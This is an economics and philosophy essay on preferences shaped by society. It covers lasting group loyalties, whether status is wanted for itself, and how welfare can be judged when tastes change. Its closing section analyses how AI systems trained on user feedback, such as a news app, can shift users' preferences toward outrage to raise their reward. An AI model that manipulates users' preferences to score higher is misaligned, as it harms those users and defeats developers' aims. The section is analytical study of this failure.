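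The lottery rules out the possibility that the more patriotic men chose to travel. The men had left the army long before they answered the survey, and nobody was rewarding them for feeling Spanish, so a temporary reminder is an unlikely explanation. A change of belief could explain the sympathy, since a Catalan who spent a year in Andalusia may have learned that Andalusians were not as he had imagined. It explains a stronger attachment to Spain less easily, though a survey answer is weaker evidence of attachment than a choice that required some sacrifice.

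An American assimilation policy backfired, and the evidence is especially informative because it comes from choices with serious consequences. After the First World War, several states banned the German language from their schools, partly to turn the children of German immigrants into Americans. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka followed the affected children into adulthood. They were more likely than comparable German Americans to marry within their ethnic group and to give their own children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

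Parents may have responded to the ban by working harder to pass on their culture at home, as Bisin and Verdier's model would predict, and the children may also have resented it. Either way, the children chose spouses and baby names decades after leaving school, when no teacher could reward or punish them, and they chose against what the school had wanted. They may have expected a harder time from other Americans and kept to people they could rely on. That would be a belief rather than a changed preference, but it less obviously explains why they would give a baby a conspicuously German name.

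The German names are stronger evidence of persistence than anything from the camps, the laboratory or the football surveys, and the Spanish men's loyalties come next. Both resemble the case of the East Germans whose views on redistribution outlasted the regime that had taught them. But Spain existed before these men joined the army, and German families had a language and customs before anyone tried to suppress them, so these policies strengthened attachments to groups that already existed. Sherif and Tajfel created groups from scratch, but they stopped measuring within weeks or minutes. To find out whether a wholly invented group can become a lasting final end, someone would have to assign strangers to one at random, let them live with it for a year, remove every reward for belonging, and return much later to ask what they would still give up for it.

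## Is status wanted for itself or for what it brings?

The boys in Tajfel's experiments accepted less money for their own group so that it would finish ahead of the other one. People also make sacrifices to get ahead as individuals. Some economists treat status as a final end and include rank in the utility function alongside food and leisure, because they assume people like ranking above others. Others treat status as an instrumental end. They assume people care only about ordinary goods, such as a good job or marriage, and want high rank because it helps them get these.

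### Two neighbours and two cars

Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people buy conspicuous goods to display their status. James Duesenberry wrote in 1949 about keeping up with the Joneses, which people may do even when nobody is watching them, and in 1985 Robert Frank modelled people who care about their rank. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, fit such ideas into one formula:

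*U* = *m* + φ(*y*, *y*₋)

Here *y* is what a person spends on visible goods, *y*₋ is what each of her peers spends on them, and *m* is the money she has left. The term φ is what she gains or loses from comparing her spending with theirs. If only rank matters to her, outspending a rival by £1 is as good as outspending him by £100. In other versions of φ, the size of the gap matters too.

Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours, and each could spend £3,000 on a smarter car that is no better to drive. Having the smarter car is worth £5,000 to either of them, having the shabbier one is as bad as losing £5,000, and having equally smart cars is worth nothing. The table gives Anna's payoff first and then Ben's, in thousands of pounds.

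| | Ben keeps his old car | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna keeps her old car** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **Anna buys** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each neighbour does better by buying, whatever the other does. Both buy, so they end up level, as they were before, but each is £3,000 poorer. Frank described a similar dilemma in which two workers both work longer than they would like because each wants to outproduce the other. If a tax raised the price of the smarter car to £6,000, neither neighbour would buy it, so both would be better off and neither would pay any tax.

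The example doesn't depend on why being ahead is worth £5,000. The reason might be pride, but suppose instead that a local firm will give a £10,000 contract to whichever neighbour looks more successful, and will toss a coin if they look the same. Being ahead is then worth 10, being level 5 on average, and being behind nothing. Every payoff in the table rises by 5, so Anna and Ben make the same choices as before. A status race is therefore not evidence that anyone in it wants status for its own sake.

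### Saving for a son's marriage

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, built a model in which people compete for rank without valuing it for itself. They care about what they consume, whom they marry and how their sons fare. Each woman has some quality that men value but cannot buy, so something other than price has to decide who marries whom. If several men propose to her, she accepts the richest. A father can therefore get his son a better match by leaving him more money.

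Cole and colleagues begin with a version that covers two generations, which some numbers can illustrate. Suppose every father has £100,000 to divide between his own consumption, *c*, and his son's, *s*, and that his utility is ln *c* + ln *s* + *v*. The value of the son's marriage, *v*, runs from 0 for the least sought-after partner to 0.2 for the most sought-after, which is worth about as much as 22 per cent more consumption. If marriage did not depend on wealth, every father would save half his money. When it does, they save these amounts:

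| Son's partner | Value of the match | Father saves |
|---|---|---|
| **Least sought-after** | 0 | £50,000 |
| **Middle** | 0.1 | £65,400 |
| **Most sought-after** | 0.2 | £71,300 |

The fathers all start with the same wealth, so any of them could copy any other, and in equilibrium they must all be equally well off. The father at the bottom saves only the £50,000 he would choose anyway, because saving less could not get his son a worse match. Each of the others saves more, and the extra sacrifice exactly cancels the value of the better match. If a lottery assigned the partners instead, every father would save £50,000 and could expect a match worth 0.1, which would leave him better off than the competition does.

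People with the same tastes can also sustain a different custom over many generations. In what Cole and colleagues call an aristocratic equilibrium, a man inherits his father's standing, and a family that marries out of its place loses its standing for good. A woman may then refuse a richer man of lower birth because her sons would lose standing. Saving more no longer helps a family secure a better match, so families save only what they would if marriage were not at stake. The custom survives only if people care enough about their descendants and families near the bottom are too poor to buy their way up.

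Cole and colleagues offer this as one reason why some countries save and grow faster than others. An economist who put rank directly into the utility function would have to assume, without explanation, that people in the faster-growing countries care more about it. Yet such a function would describe men's behaviour well in the society where wealth decides marriages. Cole and colleagues derive one that adds a man's rank to his utility from consumption. They call it a "reduced form", meaning that it summarises the effects of the marriage custom, and it would no longer describe men's behaviour if the custom changed.

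Cole and colleagues' model explains the very rich less well. They ask why a man like Donald Trump, who seemed to have more money than he could spend in several lifetimes, kept working long days and taking enormous risks. They answer that everyone would like to be the richest person in the world. In their model, however, a man wants to be richer than his rivals only because of what it does for his family. If a billionaire has no children and already gets every invitation he wants, it is easier to suppose that he likes being ahead for its own sake.

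### Fashion with fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker did put status into the utility function, in order to keep tastes fixed. Fashion looks like a bad case for them, since people once wanted bustles and now do not. They replied that what people want is social distinction, and that clothes are a way of producing it, much as listening produces music appreciation. A person's distinction is

*R* = *D* + *h*

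where *h* is what she contributes by dressing well, giving to the right charities and so on, and *D* is what she gets from her social environment. Distinction is scarce, so when other people gain some, her *D* usually falls.

Suppose a woman has an income of 100 and a *D* of 10, and a unit of distinction costs her 1. If she always devotes a fifth of her resources, counting *D*, to distinction, she wants 22 units and buys 12. If only her income doubles, she wants 42 and buys 32. If everyone's income doubles, her rivals dress better too, and her *D* might fall to zero. She would then want 40 units and have to buy them all. She spends more on fashion than if she alone had become richer, and ends up with less distinction. This is why Stigler and Becker expect people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

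The theory also suggests that fashions should occur in goods that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon. This is why there are no fashions in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. Stigler and Becker answer the complaint that people seem to choose new things just because they are new by saying that newness is not the goal, just as runners do not go round a track to reach a new destination. But they take the desire for distinction as given, so they leave open whether people want distinction for itself.

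### Paying for applause, points and decals

Researchers have tried to test whether people want status for itself by removing everything else that a high rank could bring and seeing whether people will still give up money for it. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, put 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania into groups of four and gave each student 30 cards. The students chose how many cards to send to the experimenter, who drew one from each group's pile to pick a winner. The winner's chance of then getting $20 was equal to the share of the 30 cards that he or she had kept. Sending more cards made a student more likely to win the draw but less likely to get the money after winning.

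For 36 of the students, the experimenter announced the winner of the draw and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. These students sent 17.7 cards on average, while those who expected no announcement sent 16.1. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of the others, would have sent about 13. If everyone in a group sent the average number, the prospect of being congratulated lowered each player's expected winnings from about $2.32 to $2.05. The whole difference in cards sent came from men, who sent 19.7 with the announcement and 16.7 without it. Women sent about 15.3 either way.

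Huberman and colleagues concluded that people pursue status as an end in itself. The students parted afterwards, so winning could hardly have helped them later. But an experimenter who asks a group to applaud also suggests that the draw is worth winning, and a student may enjoy applause without caring about rank.

In *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons*, Nieboer (2022) recruited 477 people in London and paid them a flat £1 a round for decoding letters. In most sessions they could spend some or all of it on extra points before a screen showed their score next to those of two other participants. The instructions mentioned no ranking and the experiment gave no award for a high score, yet at least half of the participants bought points. Many did so even when the other two had already seen their real scores, so they cannot all have been trying to look clever. Some may have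 bought points only because the screen offered little else to do, but that would not explain why participants spent twice as much when they did not yet know how the others had done.

In the experiment by Freer and colleagues, participants earned money and could spend it on decals, digital stickers that their peers could see but that had no other use. In later rounds, participants could change their purchase after seeing what the others had bought. When the others spent more on average, participants raised their own spending by about the same amount. People bought decals even when their peers were anonymous, and bought more when everyone could see each other's identities.

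Rank alone explained these purchases poorly. Someone who wants only to come second should spend just enough to pass the person in third place, and few participants did. In the version of φ that fitted best, people compare themselves with each peer in turn, and falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases. In Freer and colleagues' illustration, being one unit ahead of a peer adds 0.45 to utility, while being one unit behind subtracts 0.83 and a second unit behind subtracts only another 0.14. If this is right, what looks like a desire for rank is closer to a desire not to fall behind the people nearby.

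*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) found a similar effect of visibility in a simulation. Status goods made up about 35 per cent of purchases by language-model agents when the agents met and talked, and 21 per cent when they did not. The agents may only have reproduced a pattern in the human writing they were trained on, so their purchases are poor evidence of why people show off.

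### A platinum card without the platinum

Choices over a few pence or cents may be a poor guide to larger purchases. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year. The bank telephoned 835 holders of its gold card and offered some a platinum card and others the same benefits on a card that still looked gold. Both offers cost an extra $26 a year. Of the customers offered the platinum card, 21.0 per cent accepted, compared with 13.7 per cent of those offered the gold version. In a follow-up survey of people who had turned down the gold version, only 1 per cent doubted that its benefits would be as good as the platinum card's.

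However, the callers also told customers who were offered platinum, "I'm sure everybody will notice the difference when they see it!" That may have persuaded some people who would not otherwise have thought about whether others would notice their card. A second experiment avoided this problem. The bank offered 93 platinum customers a new diamond card with the same benefits, and told some of them that people with lower incomes could now get platinum. Of those who heard this, 40.5 per cent wanted the diamond card, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. The sample is small, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

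These customers were paying for something other than airport lounges and a higher credit limit. But looking rich can help someone impress a client or a future father-in-law. Bursztyn and colleagues could not remove that benefit, so their data fit the marriage model about as well as they fit Veblen's account.

In a further online experiment with 405 people, participants who had just written about something that made them proud were willing to pay less for luxury clothing, relative to ordinary clothing, than participants who had described a film. This is harder to explain by the practical benefits of status, because a proud memory does not change what an expensive shirt can do for its owner's career. The result suggests that people buy luxury clothing partly to feel better about themselves, which Tajfel and Turner thought was also why people favour their own group. Status would then still be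 a means to an end, in this case self-esteem rather than a job or a marriage.

### Ranks at work

If workers value a high rank for itself, publishing their ranks should make them work harder. Anik Ashraf (2022), in *Performance Ranks, Conformity, and Cooperation*, tested this for five months with 366 knitters in a Bangladeshi sweater factory. Some learned only their own rank, some also saw their colleagues' ranks, and a control group got feedback without ranks. Private ranks had no effect on output on average. Public ranks reduced output by 1.5 per cent, even though the knitters were paid a fixed sum per sweater and so earned less when they made fewer.

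The fall in performance came from knitters who had friends in the same public ranking, particularly those who were well ahead of their friends. Knitters with no friends in the ranking, if anything, sped up. Those with friends seem to have given up both pay and rank to avoid standing out from them. They may still have liked a high rank, but their friends' goodwill mattered more. Ashraf lists five earlier studies in which public ranks raised performance and two in which they lowered it.

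In *Rank Incentives*, Iwan Barankay reports a three-year trial with 1,754 furniture salespeople, who earned commission and had all been told how they ranked. When Barankay stopped telling some of them, their sales rose by 11 per cent, though only the men's sales changed. Being told their rank clearly affected the men, even though rank brought no direct financial benefit. But the effect was larger where they could switch between brands of furniture, so some may have used their rank to judge which brands they were good at selling.

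People also differ in how much they want to be compared. Lim (2025), in *To Each Their Own*, asked 793 workers what they would pay for information about their peers, either before or after a task. Some were competitive, some wanted to learn, and some did not care. Another 15 per cent preferred not to have the information beforehand because they found it stressful. Giving everyone the same weight on rank in a utility function would misdescribe most of them.

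### What would separate the two accounts

In the laboratory, people paid for a position that could get them nothing, which is hard to explain if status is only ever a means to ordinary goods. The best reply is that they were acting out of habit. In ordinary life, being ahead usually brings other benefits, so people may try to get ahead without asking whether it will bring any this time. If so, they should gradually stop buying decals or points once they have seen that it brings them nothing, whereas people who like being ahead should keep buying. An hour in a laboratory is too short to show whether they would stop.

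Researchers could also look for cases where rank has stopped deciding something important. Suppose a town has always given places at its best school to the children of its richest families, then starts allocating them by lottery. Parents who saved only to get a place should save less, while parents who like being richer than their neighbours should keep saving as much as before, as should people without children.

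Both accounts could also be true. Huberman and colleagues point out that among other primates, rank determines who gets food and mates without the animals having to fight. Human beings may have inherited a liking for rank because it brought their ancestors food and mates. People today could then want rank for its own sake, even though the desire exists because of what rank once brought.

### Any ladder or this one

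A general desire for rank would explain why people seek a higher position, but not why they care about a particular ranking that somebody invented. Freer's participants cannot have arrived wanting decals, yet they were soon competing for them. When they heard that platinum was becoming common, many of the platinum customers moved on to the diamond card, which the bank had not yet launched. In both cases, the status symbol seems to have given people a new way to satisfy a desire they already had. The law school applicants, too, might have been just as pleased with a high place in any other ranking that people admired.

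Suppose Nadia is fortieth in her city's chess ratings and could be third in its Scrabble ratings with the same amount of practice. People there admire success at the two games equally, both games bring the same invitations and prizes, and she enjoys playing both. If she wants a high rank, or what a high rank brings, she should switch to Scrabble. If she would rather be thirty-ninth at chess than third at Scrabble, she probably now wants her chess rank for itself.

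## Do preferences still measure welfare when society has made them?

If Nadia now wants a high chess rating for its own sake, the people who rate chess players helped create a want that they also help to satisfy. In welfare economics, which studies how well off policies leave people, economists usually count someone as better off when they get more of what they prefer. By that measure, Nadia gains when she rises from fortieth to thirty-ninth. But if nobody had rated chess players, she would not have missed having a rank. Her preferences show how much she would mind losing her rank now, but not whether she is better off for having come to care about it.

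### Two towns and their traffic

Suppose a council can keep its town centre open to cars or close it to traffic, and residents' tastes adjust to the policy after a few years. Residents grow fonder of the policy they have in a settled town and tire of it in a restless one. The table shows what each policy is worth to a typical resident, in pounds a year.

| | Open streets | Car-free centre |
|---|---|---|
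| **Settled town, used to open streets** | £60 | £40 |
| **Settled town, used to a car-free centre** | £45 | £70 |
| **Restless town, used to open streets** | £40 | £60 |
| **Restless town, used to a car-free centre** | £70 | £45 |

In the settled town, people who are used to driving in the centre would lose £20 a year if the council closed the streets to cars, and people who are used to a car-free centre would lose £25 if the council reopened them. Each policy is better when judged by the preferences it produces, as compulsory insurance was among the farmers who came to dread a bad harvest. In the restless town, people living under either policy come to prefer the other, so a council that followed its residents' wishes would keep closing and reopening the streets.

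The £70 and £60 come from people with different tastes, and each sum measures only how much other spending those people would give up. If life without cars has also made residents care less about money, £70 may not represent a larger benefit than £60, so comparing the sums alone is not enough to show that the settled town should close its streets.

In *Endogenous Preference and Coalition Formation*, McCain asks whether foresight would help. In the restless town it would at least stop the cycle, because residents who expect to regret a change will leave the streets as they are. In the settled town, residents don't want the change but know they would be glad of it afterwards, and they can't tell from either set of preferences which to follow. McCain also warns against taking later preferences at face value. A villager who moves to the city and then prefers to stay may only want to avoid the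 trouble of moving again.

Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, show that changing preferences do not by themselves make competitive markets inefficient. If people know exactly how each choice will change them, and the markets have no other faults, trade still leads to an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They also argue that changing preferences do matter when markets have other faults. Their proof assumes that each person has one measure of satisfaction over a whole life, whatever tastes that life produces. The council cannot get such a measure from its residents' preferences.

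Ljubljana may be a real case of a settled town. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) reports that people protested when the city announced in 2007 that it would close its centre to cars, but that approval was high once the ban was in place. Residents may have feared that shops would close and then seen them stay open. If so, their later view was better informed, and the council should follow it. It is harder to say which view the council should follow if residents knew the same facts before and after the ban and their preferences still changed.

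### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Companies that advertise have a more obvious interest than councils in changing what people want. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. It would make sense to find him those goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and they worked harder the more he tried to satisfy them, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

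Galbraith thought rich societies create many of the wants they satisfy. People want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and firms spend heavily on advertising to create further wants. "Production only fills a void that it has itself created", he wrote. He concluded that economists could not assume people were better off because they produced and consumed more. He added that a want cannot be very urgent if people can be persuaded into it, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

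Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, but argued that this does not show those wants are unimportant. He thought people were probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote some, and schools teach children to enjoy literature, but few people think this makes literature worthless.

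The two men could disagree about the same facts because the value of a purchase depends on which tastes are used to measure it. Suppose an advertisement makes a shopper value a gadget at £30 when she had valued it at nothing, and she buys it for £20. By her new tastes she has gained £10, and by her old ones she has wasted £20. The sums are the same if a teacher persuades a pupil to value a £20 set of novels at £30. So the fact that someone else created the want cannot explain why the gadget is a waste and the novels are a good buy.

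Hayek is right on that point. He also recalled Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance, which suggests that a learned want can feel more urgent than hunger. But Galbraith is still right that a firm cannot prove it has done people good just by satisfying a want it created, because the £10 gain appears only if we already accept the new tastes as the standard. The teacher likewise needs some other reason to think the pupil is better off for reading Austen.

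Hayek and Galbraith also disagreed about whether producers control what consumers want. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants. He denied that any producer could, because each is only one influence among many, and rivals and neighbours pull the consumer in other directions. Stigler and Becker went further and treated advertising as a change in what buyers believe they are getting. Galbraith could answer that rival carmakers all want people to buy cars, and that hardly anyone makes money by advertising an evening at home. Neither Hayek nor Galbraith measured how far these influences cancel out. Dold and Lewis (2022), in *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences*, find that changing preferences play a significant part elsewhere in Hayek's work, although he said that economists should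 take preferences as given.

### Sour grapes and low expectations

People can also stop wanting things that they would have enjoyed. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to what a person can get. Suppose the fox would once have given up ten mice for the grapes, but after a fence kept him out of the vineyard, he would not give up one. Judged by his present preferences, the fence does him no harm, but only because it changed those preferences.

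Elster accepted that people can have good reasons to adapt their preferences to their situation. A footballer who realises that he will never play for his country may deliberately turn to coaching. The fox, by contrast, changes his preference without noticing, to spare himself frustration. One sign of sour grapes is that the old preference returns once the obstacle is gone. A fox who had eaten plenty of grapes and found that he preferred mice would still prefer mice after the fence around the grapes came down.

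The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with poverty. In a passage that McCain quotes, he wrote that deprived people come to terms with their deprivation, so measures of pleasure or satisfied desire may not show how badly off they are. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, but only 2.5 per cent of those surveyed described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to.

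These examples are persuasive because illness and dirty water harm people even when they have stopped complaining. Outsiders have a weaker case when they disagree with people about what makes a life good. Uma Narayan, a feminist philosopher, discussed women in a Sufi community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They knew that this limited their comfort and education, but it also brought them respect. An outsider who attributes their choice to conditioning ignores the thought they have given it. Elizabeth Barnes raised a similar objection on behalf of disabled people, who often say their lives go well, but others dismiss this as adaptation.

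Discounting such preferences can therefore be disrespectful, depending on what someone proposes to do about them. A health minister who doubts that a widow's contentment shows she is healthy can open a clinic and let her decide whether to go. The objection is harder to answer if the minister overrules what the women want, either by banning the veil or by paying for the clinic with money they wanted spent on a school.

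### The recruit and his regiment

Daniel wants to be a carpenter, but the army conscripts him at 18. By 25 he loves his regiment and has signed on for another ten years. If he had become a carpenter, he would have come to love carpentry instead. The table gives his ratings of the two lives out of 100, at 18 and at 25.

| | Regiment | Carpentry |
|---|---|---|
| **At 18** | 40 | 60 |
| **At 25, as a soldier** | 80 | 50 |
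| **At 25, as a carpenter** | 30 | 70 |

Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for judging whether a change like Daniel's makes a person better off, and these standards lead to different answers.

| Standard | Was conscription good for Daniel? |
|---|---|
| **Initial preferences** | No |
| **Later preferences** | Yes, as a soldier; no, as a carpenter |
| **Long-run preferences** | Yes, if he would have moved into army life by steps he welcomed |
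| **Informed reflection** | Yes, if his love of the regiment survives the facts and some time away |
| **Past and future selves** | Yes, if his 18-year-old self counts for less than a third |
| **Objective list of goods** | Depends on how comradeship compares with danger and lost freedom |

If we measure welfare by people's initial preferences, no one can justify changing those preferences by pointing to people's later gratitude. But by this standard, schooling also harms a child who hates lessons and later loves books. Measuring welfare by later preferences avoids that result, but it can count whatever happened as good, since Daniel would have been content either way. It also favours the army that is best at indoctrinating its recruits.

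von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, looks for a ranking that does not depend on either moment. In his model, *x* is what a person consumes, and *q*, a record of past consumption, shapes their tastes. It changes according to

d*q*/d*t* = *Qx* − α*q*

where *Q* gives the effect of present consumption and α is the rate at which old influences fade. Becker and Murphy's stock of past smoking changes in the same way. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes adaptive in a broader sense than Elster does, meaning that people value what they have more than they would if they were used to something else, as in the settled town.

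He then defines an improvement path as one along which the person is always at least as well off as just before, judged by their tastes at that point, and strictly better off at the end. He proves that if no such path leads back to its start, and some further conditions hold, a single function *V* ranks all situations. *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement path leads from *x* to *y*, starting with tastes adapted to *x*. The restless town has no such ranking, because closing the streets and reopening them are both improvements, and together they return the town to where it started. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker reports that there are no improvement paths that lead back to their start if and only if tastes are adaptive.

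At 18, Daniel would refuse to join the army full time. But he might enjoy one day a week in the reserves, then want two once he was used to one, and so on until he was a full-time soldier. Because he would welcome each step, *V* ranks the army above carpentry for him. Another recruit with the same ratings at 18 and 25 might never want the first day. Once a soldier, he might gladly take one day off a week for carpentry, then two. For him, *V* ranks carpentry higher. Conscripting both men would not reveal this difference between them.

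This standard works well for sudden deprivation. Taking away a village's clean water makes people worse off by the tastes they have at the time, so it doesn't become an improvement when they later stop minding. But the standard gives poor results for addiction. When a person's tastes change and they change what they buy within a fixed budget, von Weizsäcker treats each change in what they buy as an improvement or at least no loss. A man who spends more and more of a fixed income on heroin as his craving grows would therefore never count as getting worse off. The model leaves out the harm because it includes no comparison of how well off he is with the craving and without it.

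Another approach is to count only preferences that survive informed reflection. The army could give Daniel six months away from barracks, tell him the injury rates and explain how his training was meant to change him. If he still wanted to go back, his preference would count. This would expose a love that depended on false beliefs, but telling people about an influence does not always undo it. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) gave terminally ill patients a form on which to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, but only 43 per cent did when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained the pre-ticked options and let the patients choose again. Only two of 132 changed their answer.

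Reflection is also a weaker guide to welfare when a person's whole way of life has changed. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) describes a man who buys cake at work but regrets it afterwards because he is training for a marathon. His other aims show which preference suits him better, and moving the cakes to another shelf would not change those aims. But seven years in the army may change Daniel's friends, his ambitions and what he admires. He will then reflect as a soldier, and will probably approve of the regiment for the same reasons he came to love it.

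The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would include the ratings of Daniel's past and future selves. Each option's score is a weighted average of the ratings from the selves who would live through it. If Daniel's 18-year-old self has weight *w* and his 25-year-old self has weight 1 − *w*, the regiment scores 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*) and carpentry scores 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*). The regiment scores higher if *w* is less than one third. With equal weights, carpentry scores higher, by 65 to 60. The result also depends on whether a soldier's 80 really means more than a carpenter's 70, which is the same problem the council had with its pounds. Pettigrew argues that people can make such comparisons, but Daniel would still need a reason to choose one weight over another.

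An objective list avoids these comparisons by naming things that are good for people whatever they want. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, friendship, play and the ability to plan one's own life. The regiment gives Daniel close friends but exposes him to injury, and conscription took away his choice of career. Someone has to decide how much each item matters, and a soldier who hates the regiment could score as highly as Daniel. *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* proposes a compromise that combines a society's usual measure of welfare with a separate ranking of outcomes by virtue. People would still have to agree on the virtues, and soldiers and carpenters may disagree about them.

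### Recent proposals

Climate policy has made the question more pressing. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues point out in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* that efforts to reduce smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed. If climate policy changes what people like to eat or how they like to travel, its cost may look high when judged by their old preferences but low when judged by their new ones.

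The 2026 article suggests accepting some of this uncertainty. After setting aside choices based on false information, economists can treat a person's remaining preferences as a range rather than picking one as the true one. In one example, an energy-saving appliance gives an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. A buyer who minds losses twice as much as he enjoys gains values it at −€250, while one who treats them equally values it at €250. The same person might value it either way, depending on whether the law already requires such appliances. In that case, the law might benefit or harm him by up to €250. For Daniel, the range runs from a loss of 40 points, by his ratings as a carpenter, to a gain of 30, by his ratings as a soldier.

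A range is useful when all of it lies on one side of zero. When it doesn't, the article treats preferences as strong evidence of welfare rather than as welfare itself, so economists can also consider other evidence, which for Daniel might include his health and friendships. This is a sensible way to use incomplete information, but in the hardest cases the judgment then depends heavily on an objective list. Asking people how happy they are would not avoid the problem either, because, as *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) notes, institutions may also shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives.

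Others would judge how people came by their preferences instead of adding up their welfare. Dold and Lewis (2024), in *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy*, discuss the economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap's case for making autonomy a basic standard for policy. Autonomy in this sense requires real alternatives and the ability to think about what one wants. Von Weizsäcker had similarly argued that people constantly influence one another's tastes, and that this is usually acceptable as long as nobody has a monopoly of influence. Hayek relied on the same kind of competition for influence in his reply to Galbraith.

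Daniel's regiment comes close to such a monopoly during basic training, when recruits live apart from civilians. That is a reason to object to how the army trained him, or to insist that recruits go home regularly and be free to leave, but it does not prove that he is worse off. Competition may not be enough either, since someone with a great many options may fall back on whatever is easiest, and sixty advertisers can leave a person less time to think than one would.

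Daniel's love of the regiment is also not suspect merely because other people gave it to him. If a social origin discredited that love, it would also discredit his wish to be a carpenter, which may have come from spending his Saturdays in his uncle's workshop. There would be better reason for doubt if the army had lied to him about the dangers, or if he had stopped wanting other work only because he could not get it. Even then, the doubt would bear mainly on whether the army should conscript the next 18-year-old. If the government now proposes to disband the regiment, it should count the loss to Daniel, however he came to love the regiment.

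## How should AI systems serve preferences they can change?

Daniel's regiment shaped the preferences that later led him to approve of it. An AI system that chooses what someone reads each day may do the same to its user, and developers usually train such systems to satisfy whatever preferences the user shows.

### Learning what people want

Developers usually infer what users want from what they choose or how they rate the system's output, rather than writing it down. They turn this into a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and train the system to score as high as it can. A video site, for instance, may treat each click as a sign that the viewer wanted that video.

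For chatbots, the most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, a separate model learns to give every answer a score, so that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

where *d* is A's score minus B's. If raters choose A about 73 times in 100, *d* is about 1. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores. The scores are a utility function inferred from choices, as in Samuelson's economics, though the people choosing are usually raters rather than the chatbot's eventual users.

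This method treats wants as fixed. The same answer to the same question gets the same score, even if earlier answers have changed what the user wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that developers collect the ratings at one moment, so the finished system serves the preferences recorded then while its users keep changing.

The main argument for deferring to preferences is that developers would otherwise impose their own values. Users disagree about religion, family and ambition, and a technology company has no special authority to settle these disagreements. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject preference-based training but acknowledge a democratic version of this argument, that norms people have negotiated together have a legitimacy that a developer's principles lack. A simulation by Tomašev and colleagues gives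 some support to the worry about developers. When the simulation included values set by a developer, communities lost some of their distinctiveness even if they had little influence on one another.

Deferring to raters is not the same as deferring to everyone. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. Developers could reduce that problem by recruiting different raters. Deference is harder to defend when the system itself changes what users want, because the developer must then choose which of a user's preferences to defer to, and that choice depends on the developer's values.

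### Ten days of outrage

Micah Carroll and colleagues model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a system's actions change its surroundings, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll's model has a family of reward functions, *R*θ, one for each state of mind θ that the user might be in. The system's action affects the user's next state of mind as well as the surroundings, with probabilities

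*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s* is the state of the surroundings and *a* is the action. The system can therefore change the function that scores it.

Suppose a news app can show a reader, Clara, either serious articles or articles meant to outrage her. At first she values a day of serious articles at 6 and a day of outrage at 4. After one day of outrage, she values serious articles at 3 and outrage at 9, and her tastes don't change again. The table compares ten days of each.

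| Preferences used to judge the ten days | Serious articles | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| **As they stand each day** | 60 | 85 |
| **Clara's initial preferences** | 60 | 40 |
| **The preferences that outrage produces** | 30 | 90 |

The total of 85 comes from adding 4 for the first day and 9 for each of the other nine days. An app that maximises total clicks uses roughly this first measure, since each click reflects what the reader wants at the time. Training would therefore favour outrage even if no one at the company meant to change Clara and the app had no aims of its own.

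Planning further ahead makes this worse. An app that plans for one day chooses serious articles, by 6 to 4, but one that plans for two days chooses outrage, by 13 to 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for users who have two possible sets of preferences and cannot switch back. A system that judges each moment by the user's preferences at that moment will change those preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the new ones allow a higher long-run average score than it could get without changing them.

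Systems that plan only for the short term have a different fault. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers distrust the site, and only a system that plans beyond today can take that distrust into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait, so developers cannot remove all bad influence just by changing how far ahead a system plans.

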